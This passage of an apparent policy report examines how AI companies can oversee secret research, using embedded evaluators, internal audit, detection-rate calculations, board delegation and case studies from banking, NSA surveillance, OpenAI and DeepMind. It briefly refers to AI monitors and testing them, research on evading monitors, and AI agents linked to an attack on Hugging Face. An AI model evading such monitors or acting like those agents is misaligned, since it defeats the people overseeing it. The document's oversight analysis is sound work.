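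Short visits suit a narrow question, such as whether a monitor works. A standing team can notice when a project changes course or staff stop mentioning it. Anthropic notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge could cover either arrangement, so anyone who relies on it should ask how long the evaluators stay and what they can access without permission.

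*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes four levels of assurance that are useful for discussing such questions. METR's October 2025 review belongs near the bottom because it relied on the company's answers. The top level calls for continuous checks that would hold up against deception. An embedded team comes closer to this because it is always there and can compare what managers tell it with the records. But it could make a claim about deception only if it could choose which records to examine and somebody had tested whether it would catch a lie.

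More access also brings more security risk. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the researchers' reasoning. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) called this a near miss. Company laptops reduce this danger if the sensitive files never leave the company's network.

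### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

The sharpest criticism of the arrangement appeared before the arrangement began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges was responding to Amodei's suggestion that embedded evaluators had a precedent in the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules are stricter. An auditor who had lived with or dated somebody at the audited company would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges suspects METR would too under such rules.

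Another concern is money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected Coefficient Giving's money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

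The other objections are simpler. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its regulator's access.

There are good answers to some of the doubts about METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so its survival should not depend on any single $10 million grant. An evaluator also needs tokens to run the models it tests. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. It could remove most of the objection by buying those tokens and accepting free ones only for tests of the company that supplies them.

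METR's record also counts in its favour. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published either judgment. However, the unflattering claims METR left out in May count against it. Publishing as much of the evidence as the company allows, as Cotra proposes, would answer Gyges better than any statement about integrity.

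The number of auditors matters less than Gyges suggests. No auditor reads everything, and six who can choose what to look at may learn more than 60 who wait to be given files. But six still couldn't follow 1,000 projects, so they would need internal audit, or AI tools they controlled themselves, to do much of the searching.

METR alone cannot limit Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Evaluators who know they could lose access may soften a judgment without noticing, and METR admitted that its need for good relations affected how hard it pushed back on redactions in May. A contract could help by fixing the length of access, requiring the company to give public reasons for ending it early, and letting the evaluators publish a final report if it does. The company could still break the contract, but the public would be able to see that it had.

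Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap and would settle some of the factual questions, but part of the disagreement would remain because Amodei and METR describe the job differently. Schuett notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation and not an auditor. METR's staff are valuable as researchers with unusual access, but they lack the powers they would need to substitute for a regulator.

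### What happened with supervisors in banks

Government supervisors have worked closely with banks for decades, so there is good evidence on whether such supervision helps. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, spend more time on the largest banks in each of its districts than on similar banks in districts with bigger ones. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this difference to study the effects of supervision in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had more stable results, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

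Who employs the supervisors also matters. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules. Leniency was associated with more bank failures. The economists found no sign that state supervisors were seeking jobs at the banks. Their leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources.

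This suggests that an AI company needs more than personally honest evaluators. An evaluator whose organisation hopes for a long relationship with the company may be lenient for the same kind of reason as a state supervisor who worries about local jobs. Alternating between two organisations would let the board compare them. If one raises twice as many concerns about the same research group, the board should find out why.

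Working closely with a team can also make reviewers less willing to challenge it. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not seen it coming. Beim described staff, some of them experts with full access to the banks' records, who deferred to the banks they examined and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Rotating evaluators every year or two would make such deference less likely, though each new evaluator would need months to learn the company.

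Even supervisors who find a problem may not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they identified. Depositors did not know about the warnings, because American bank supervisors keep their findings confidential.

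Amodei's comparison with banks therefore leaves out a difference in powers. A bank supervisor can demand any record and order changes but can't tell the public what is wrong, whereas METR can only tell the public. An AI company that wanted the benefits of both would need a regulator with legal powers as well as evaluators who can publish. Until such a regulator exists, outside reviewers can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing, so a company that restricts publication loses most of the benefit of having them.

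### What a clean report is worth

In May 2025 Microsoft announced the result of a review into concerns, raised by employees and journalists, that the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud service and AI in the war in Gaza. Microsoft had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. After interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents, Microsoft reported no evidence to date that the military had used these products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

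In August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians. Microsoft ordered another review, this time led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including details of how much storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the ministry.

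The later reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and, like the earlier reviewers, did not read the customer's files. The earlier reviewers could presumably have found the storage figures in those records too, but may not have known that the figures mattered. The Guardian had told the later reviewers what to look for, and Smith credited it with information that Microsoft could not get for itself, partly because of the company's privacy promises to customers.

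So the May finding may have been perfectly honest and still worth very little. Its value depended on how likely the reviewers were to find this kind of misuse if it existed, and Microsoft gave no estimate of that. A board can work out how much such an estimate matters. Suppose that it believes 5% of a certain group of projects are harmful, and that the reviewer wrongly raises an alarm about 5% of the harmless ones. If *d* is the chance that the reviewer detects a harmful project, then

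chance of harm after a clean report = 0.05(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.05(1 − *d*) + 0.95 × 0.95]

Of 1,000 such projects, 50 are harmful. A reviewer who detects 30% of them finds 15 and passes the other 35, along with about 902 harmless ones. A clean report from this reviewer lowers the chance that a project is harmful only from 5% to 3.7%. A reviewer who detects 80% passes 10 harmful projects, so a clean report lowers the chance to 1.1%.

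| Chance of detecting a harmful project | Chance of harm after a clean report | Chance of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 46% |

The reviewer in the top row is as likely to raise an alarm about a harmless project as a harmful one, so the board learns nothing from the report, however long it is. The right-hand column shows that more than half of the alarms are false even with the best of these reviewers, so the board should investigate an alarm before acting on it.

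Reviewers usually can't say what their detection rate is, but the company can measure it. Internal audit could hide 20 harmless test projects in the records, with false labels like the one on the persuasion model, and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds six, the best estimate is 30%, though with such a small test the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Real offenders may hide their work better than auditors do, so the test probably overstates the detection rate, but it is still much better than a guess. In 2025, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic test its monitors on models with known faults.

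Adding a second reviewer helps if that person examines different evidence. Suppose internal audit detects 30% of harmful projects and an embedded team detects 80%, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, two clean reports reduce the chance of harm to about 0.8%. But if the embedded team reads only the files internal audit has selected, it will tend to miss the same projects, and its clean report will provide much less reassurance. The team should therefore choose at least some of its own records and hear from staff directly. After the dismissals at OpenAI, few staff may be willing to talk to the team unless the company puts in writing what they may share.

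A company should divide the work between inside and outside reviewers according to whom it suspects. Internal audit is the best choice for finding researchers who mislead their managers, because it can check records every week at little extra cost. Outside review of documents suits a narrow claim, such as whether a survey supports a conclusion, and reveals little confidential information. If the chief executive or the board might be involved, or if the public has to rely on the answer, the company needs outsiders who can do their own searches and publish what they find. Alongside any statement that they found nothing wrong, they should also publish their detection rate, or at least a list of what they could not examine.

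## Delegating authority over secret programmes and checking those who hold it

Outside reviewers can do their own searches and publish the results only if somebody with authority over the company allows it. The board of directors holds that authority and delegates part of it to a committee. The committee relies on a responsible officer, the executive who approves and supervises sensitive research from day to day. It also relies on reviewers who check both the officer and the research group. The officer and the reviewers must report back to the committee, and the committee to the board. If the terms of delegation are careless, the board can lose control of a secret programme without anyone breaking a rule.

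### The chain from the board to the reviewer

A board can delegate most of this work, but it stays responsible for having a system for learning about serious dangers. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, can hold directors to this duty. In 2015 ice cream from the American company Blue Bell gave people listeria, and three died. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that managers had known of contamination for years while the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. In 2019 the state's supreme court let the case go ahead, saying that directors must make a genuine effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business. The risk from dangerous research is surely as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

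One workable division of authority looks like this:

| | May delegate | Must keep | Must hear without asking | Can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Reviews and routine approvals | The list of forbidden work, exceptions to it, and the choice of committee members | Overruled objections, refusals of access, the number and cost of restricted projects | Permanently |
| Committee | Investigations and tests | Approval of the riskiest projects | New restricted projects, serious incidents, broken conditions | Until the board decides |
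| Responsible officer | Daily supervision | A personal signature on every restriction | Worrying results, changes of aim | Until the committee decides |
| Reviewer | Specialist tests | The choice of records and the wording of conclusions | Changes to the project, its staff or its logs | For three days |

Everyone in the chain can stop a project, and the project's own leaders can't restart it. A short pause usually costs little. An average project at the example company uses about 820 accelerator-hours in three days, worth some $1,600 at $2 an hour. Pausing a run that uses 20 million hours over 100 days would cost $1.2 million for three days, so for the largest runs a committee member should be available within hours to confirm or lift the stop.

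The column listing what each level must be told without asking matters most, because directors can't ask about a project they have never heard of. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs a reporting system for a hypothetical AI programme run by the US government, and most of it would suit a company. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. The level of ability that triggers a report would be well below the one that triggers a halt, to give leaders time to think.

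The size of the factor affects how often a company tests its models. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI would run three rounds of tests under these rules, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind would run one each.

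Urgent news needs a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for warnings of imminent threats. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, knew about its agents' message board at least two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody senior understood what it meant.

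Routine news can also get lost in a long reporting chain. Suppose that a manager, the responsible officer and the committee each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive. The board hears only 51% of them (0.8³). If reviewers also send serious warnings straight to the board, and 80% of those arrive regardless of whether the same warnings get through the chain, the board hears about 90% of the serious ones.

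### Who controls the need-to-know list

Internal oversight can't work if the reviewer isn't allowed to learn that the project exists. Whoever controls the need-to-know list also chooses the reviewers, yet companies often treat the list as a security matter and leave it to the project's leader. A leader who wants an easy review can add a friendly lawyer and refuse a critical one, and neither decision will look like misconduct. The managers of Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, kept privacy staff uninformed partly in this way.

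The research group should be able to propose names, since it knows whose help it needs. Someone outside the group, such as the head of security, should decide. A few people should also be on every list because of their jobs: the head of internal audit, one member of the board committee, one lawyer who doesn't report to the project's sponsor, and one technical reviewer. Nobody in management should be able to refuse these people. If the head of security thinks one of them is a security risk, the committee can choose a substitute but can't leave the place empty.

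Any other refusal should be in writing, with a reason, and the committee should see it within a week. A record of refusals is itself useful evidence, because a reviewer who sees that a project has turned down three different monitoring specialists knows to ask about its monitoring.

Each reviewer added to a secret project makes a leak more likely, which is the usual objection to adding them. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. Adding four reviewers to a project of 40 people raises the chance of a leak from 33% to 36%. For a project of six, it rises from about 6% to 10%. The increase is larger for the smaller project, but colleagues are also least likely to speak up in the smallest projects, so reviewers are more useful there.

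### The American surveillance programme

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some international messages without a court order. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general (internal investigators) of five agencies, describes how the government ran the programme.

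On paper, the controls were strict. The president had to renew the programme about every 45 days, or roughly 43 times by the time it ended in January 2007. Each time, the CIA assessed the terrorist threat, its director and the defence secretary signed the assessment, and a Justice Department lawyer advised whether the surveillance was still reasonable under the constitution. The attorney general could then certify it, though no law required him to. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told the inspectors that the certificate reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it. He also thought it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme.

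But the CIA analysts who wrote the threat assessments didn't know at first what they were for, because nobody had told them about the programme. When they had finished, the CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally from a senior White House official, about terrorists' ability and intention to attack the United States again. It also recommended authorising the surveillance. If CIA lawyers thought a draft didn't make a compelling case for renewal, they asked the analysts to revise it or provide more information about threats. No CIA director ever refused to sign. A review is not an effective check on a programme if weak cases are sent back to be strengthened and none is ever refused.

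The White House also restricted access to the programme for people who might have objected. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it from October 2001 until he left the department in May 2003, according to passages quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report*. His superior, Jay Bybee, told the inspectors he was "surprised" to learn about Yoo's work from the media, as Talking Points Memo's *Only Yoo* recounts. The NSA's inspector general did not get clearance until August 2002, ten months after the programme began. According to a leaked draft of that office's report, quoted in emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, the office could not establish exactly why, but the agency's general counsel said that the president would not allow it.

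The court that normally approves such surveillance was hardly better informed. Its chief judge first saw the president's authorisation in August 2002 but could not take a copy or discuss it with the other judges, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. The NSA briefed the full court only in January 2006, after the New York Times revealed the programme.

Keeping people out meant that serious gaps in the legal opinions were found only when Yoo's successors read them in 2003. The opinions did not deal properly with the part of the surveillance law that covers wartime, and did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme, and the White House counsel signed in the attorney general's place. Senior officials at the department and the FBI prepared to resign, and the president agreed to change the programme.

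The secrecy had a serious purpose, and the White House briefed some members of Congress from October 2001. Starting with very few people may also have been reasonable in the weeks after an attack, but that doesn't explain why only one lawyer in the office had access to the programme a year and a half later. The president's staff had ordered the programme, so they should not have decided who was allowed to question it.

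A 2008 law required the inspectors general to investigate. They interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents, but Yoo, the former attorney general John Ashcroft, the former CIA director George Tenet and two former White House officials declined to be interviewed or did not respond. The inspectors could demand their agencies' records but could not compel these people to talk, so they could not determine how Yoo had come to advise the White House directly, or whether Ashcroft fully knew what Yoo was advising. Even a thorough investigation several years later is a poor substitute for having someone else review the legal advice at the start.

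### What OpenAI's directors did not know

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unlike the surveillance programme's lawyers, the directors held the highest authority in their organisation and were fully entitled to the information.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. The board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner also said that on several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

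Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes one such occasion. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had approved only one. An employee also mentioned in passing to another director that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Directors who relied on prepared presentations would not have known about the missing feature approvals or the test in India.

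The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. This is compatible with much of what Toner said, since a board can lose trust in someone over wrong answers about safety without believing that a product is dangerous. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the directors' examples.

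In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of it first-hand. In testimony the court heard in 2026, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department thought a new model could skip the safety panel.

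The testimony shows how poor the board's information was, even though Altman's critics had their own motives and some of these conversations had no witnesses. The board's best evidence was a private collection of screenshots from two executives who were afraid of the person they were reporting. If the safety panel had sent its decisions straight to the directors, the directors could have known within a day which features the panel had approved.

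The board also discovered that the power to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use. After it dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A narrower power, such as letting a board committee delay one feature of GPT-4 until the panel had looked at it, might have been more useful, because very few employees would resign over such a delay.

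### DeepMind's attempts to escape Google's control

DeepMind's founders saw the problem early and tried to solve it while they still had bargaining power. When Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise.

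Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, had given the Guardian one answer on the record in January 2016, saying that the board had convened and that its purpose for the moment was mainly to educate its members. Later accounts describe a single board meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, a board member. A few months later Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

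A separate panel for DeepMind's health projects looked much stronger, because its members were unpaid public figures who could speak freely about what they found. But its independence depended on a company structure that Google could change, and the panel ended in 2018 when Google moved the health team into a new division.

The founders meanwhile tried to change who controlled DeepMind itself. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes this effort, code-named Project Mario. Over several years the founders discussed making DeepMind a partly independent company with a public purpose, and having a board that included independent directors as well as people from DeepMind and Google. They also explored outside funding. According to the Wall Street Journal, they considered a legal structure of the kind charities use, because they thought no single company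 should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and in 2021 DeepMind's staff learned that the plan had been dropped and that a review body made up mostly of senior Google staff would oversee the ethics of their work.

It failed because Google owned and funded DeepMind, covering a loss of £477 million in 2019, and AI was becoming steadily more important to Google's own products. After the sale, the founders could only ask, threaten to leave, or make a moral case. Google could let the talks go on for years and lose almost nothing.

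DeepMind's founders should have secured independent oversight in January 2014, when Google still needed their signatures. As far as public accounts show, they got a promise of a board but no enforceable terms on who would appoint its members, what the members could see or stop, or who could abolish it. Founders who sell an AI company on such a promise should expect a similar result.

### Who can stop a project now

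Anthropic has gone furthest in giving power to people who don't own the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, which gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of some major decisions.

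However, the trust cannot order anyone to stop an experiment. It would have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace directors, and wait for them to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The design that Anthropic described in 2023 also allows a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies' policies, it gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about executives. The trustees and the directors they appoint may therefore depend on the chief executive to report his or her own failings.

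The strongest body at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the original version in 2024 but left that September, when it became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the committee became part of the foundation. The committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but is not a director.

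This gives the committee a direct power to stop something, which Anthropic's trust lacks. But the power applies to releases, and a project like the persuasion model never needs to be released. OpenAI's new review procedure also covers research and internal use, so the gap may be closing. It would help if OpenAI said explicitly that the committee can stop a training run, and who must tell it when one is under way.

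Google DeepMind has the least independent arrangement. Its safety councils consist of insiders, and its legal directors have little involvement in decisions. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement about 2024, explains that other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent, employ DeepMind's workforce and that management makes the operating decisions. Management gives relevant information about research collaborations and compliance to both DeepMind's directors and Alphabet's board. Alphabet's directors could stop any project, but they also supervise a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, and two founders hold most of the shareholders' votes. By December 2026 Hassabis was both DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. This could help safety concerns reach Alphabet's leadership more quickly, but it doesn't add anyone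 independent.

### Ways to check the people who hold the power

Companies can choose among several checks on committees, officers and reviewers. Each deals with a different problem, and a determined executive could get round any of them.

| Check | Most useful against | How an executive could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Honest mistakes | Give both reviewers the same selected files |
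| Rotation | Reviewers who have grown too close to the team | Choose agreeable successors |
| Protected budget | Gradual weakening of the reviewers | Leave the money alone but delay the compute or data |
| Direct access to the board | Managers who hold back bad news | Fill the board with allies |
| Inspector general | Misconduct by senior people | Dismiss the inspector or refuse clearance |
| Government power to block | A company whose board has also failed | Keep the project too small or too secret to attract attention |

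The surveillance programme provides evidence for the first two. Yoo's opinions stood while he was the only person in the office who could read them, but new staff began to reject them within months of arriving. This rotation was accidental, but a company could get the same benefit deliberately by having a new reviewer re-examine every restricted project after a year, without first reading the old reviewer's conclusions.

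A protected budget has to include compute as well as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, shortly after the team broke up, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. The promise had no schedule, and nobody outside management was responsible for enforcing it. A better promise would give reviewers a set number of accelerator-hours per month, which they could use without permission and only the board could reduce.

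To have direct access to the board, the head of audit and any embedded evaluators should meet the committee regularly with no executives in the room, not just be invited to write to it. If these meetings are routine, asking for one doesn't look like an accusation.

Inspectors general combine several of these checks. In the American government, they work inside an agency with their own staff and a legal right to its records, and they report to both the head of the agency and Congress. If they find an especially serious problem, the head must send their report to Congress within seven days. The secretary of defence can block some of their investigations on grounds of national security, but must give Congress the reasons. A company can easily copy this last rule. Its executives could refuse an inspector access to something exceptional, but every refusal would go automatically to the board and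 to whoever appoints it.

The main weakness of inspectors general is that they can be dismissed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The NSA's inspector general was in an even weaker position in 2002, as an employee whom the agency's director had appointed. At an AI company, the body that elects directors should appoint the inspector for a fixed term and should have to publish its reasons for any early dismissal. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation could both do this now.

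### Amodei's proposal and its critics

All the checks above except the last depend on the company's consent. In November 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this was no longer good enough. He rejected a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

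Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how these would work. Companies would have to assess every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, even if they never meant to sell it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. To control the pace, a qualified agency would stop models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. In September Amodei also considered a cap on the compute used for research, but he now prefers this approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train.

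For the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports could grow over time. If each model must wait *w* days before it helps to build its successor, then

generations of models per year ≤ 365 ÷ *w*

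A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, which would restrain almost nobody today. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait four. A wait limits the number of generations but not how big a step each one is, so a company could respond by making each step larger. A longer wait also gives reviewers time to work. METR's review of Anthropic's February report took more than seven weeks, which would fit into 60 days but not into 14.

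David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", or rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses build. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) responds that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. The cost is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a much weaker objection to rules for the few companies that train the most capable models, since they can afford the tests.

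Other critics think Amodei asks for too little, or is the wrong person to ask. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposal addresses part of this objection by giving the decisive powers to government. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks Anthropic makes other companies race by racing to lead the industry.

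OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people on the same day. Parekh points out that it specifies neither an enforcer nor a waiting period. The leading companies had signed an accord at the White House at the end of September, but that was also voluntary. By early December, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats will control both houses from January, and some are preparing a comprehensive bill, but it will need the president's signature.

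An agency's power to block AI projects would be most useful when a company's board and chief executive agree to go ahead with something dangerous, because the company's own checks are weakest then. It would do little about small hidden projects such as the persuasion model, because the agency would not have heard of them. A government may also want a dangerous system for itself. The surveillance programme was a government one, and the people who ran it kept out a court and an inspector whose job was to check them. Any law that gives an agency this power should therefore cover classified work for the armed forces and intelligence services, and a committee of the legislature should see any exemptions.

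### A specimen delegation

The example company's board could put its own arrangements on a single page.

**Resolution of the board on restricted research**

1. **Scope.** This resolution covers every project with a need-to-know list, and every project that aims to make a model better at persuasion, hacking, biology or evading monitors. A project without a register entry gets no compute.
2. **The board** decides what research the company forbids. It alone may grant exceptions, and it records the reasons for each.
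3. **The research risk committee** consists of three directors who are not executives. It approves the projects in clause 1 and sets their conditions. It appoints, pays and may dismiss the head of internal audit.
4. **The responsible officer** supervises approved projects and signs every restriction, which lapses after six months. The officer doesn't belong to the research group, and no part of the officer's pay depends on its results.
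5. **Reviewers** are internal audit and the embedded evaluators. They choose which records, models and people to examine. They have 500,000 accelerator-hours a year, which only the board may reduce.
6. **Need-to-know lists.** The head of security adds and refuses names. The head of internal audit, one committee member, one lawyer from outside the project and one embedded evaluator have a place on every list. The committee may replace any of them but may not leave a place empty. It sees all other refusals within seven days.
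7. **Reports without request.** The officer tells the committee within 24 hours of any serious incident or broken condition, and within seven days of any change of aim or any use of compute 50% above the approved amount. The board hears within seven days whenever anyone overrules a reviewer. Every quarter it receives the number, cost and code names of all restricted projects.
8. **Stopping work.** A reviewer may stop a project for three days, the officer until the committee decides, and the committee until the board decides. Infrastructure staff carry out the order at once. Nobody who works on the project or gains from it may restart it.
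9. **Complaints about executives or directors.** Any member of staff may write to the committee's chair, or to the company's outside lawyers if the complaint concerns the committee. The accused person takes no part in the inquiry.
10. **Renewal.** A new reviewer re-examines each project after a year. This resolution lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it, and the board tells the owners about any change that weakens it.
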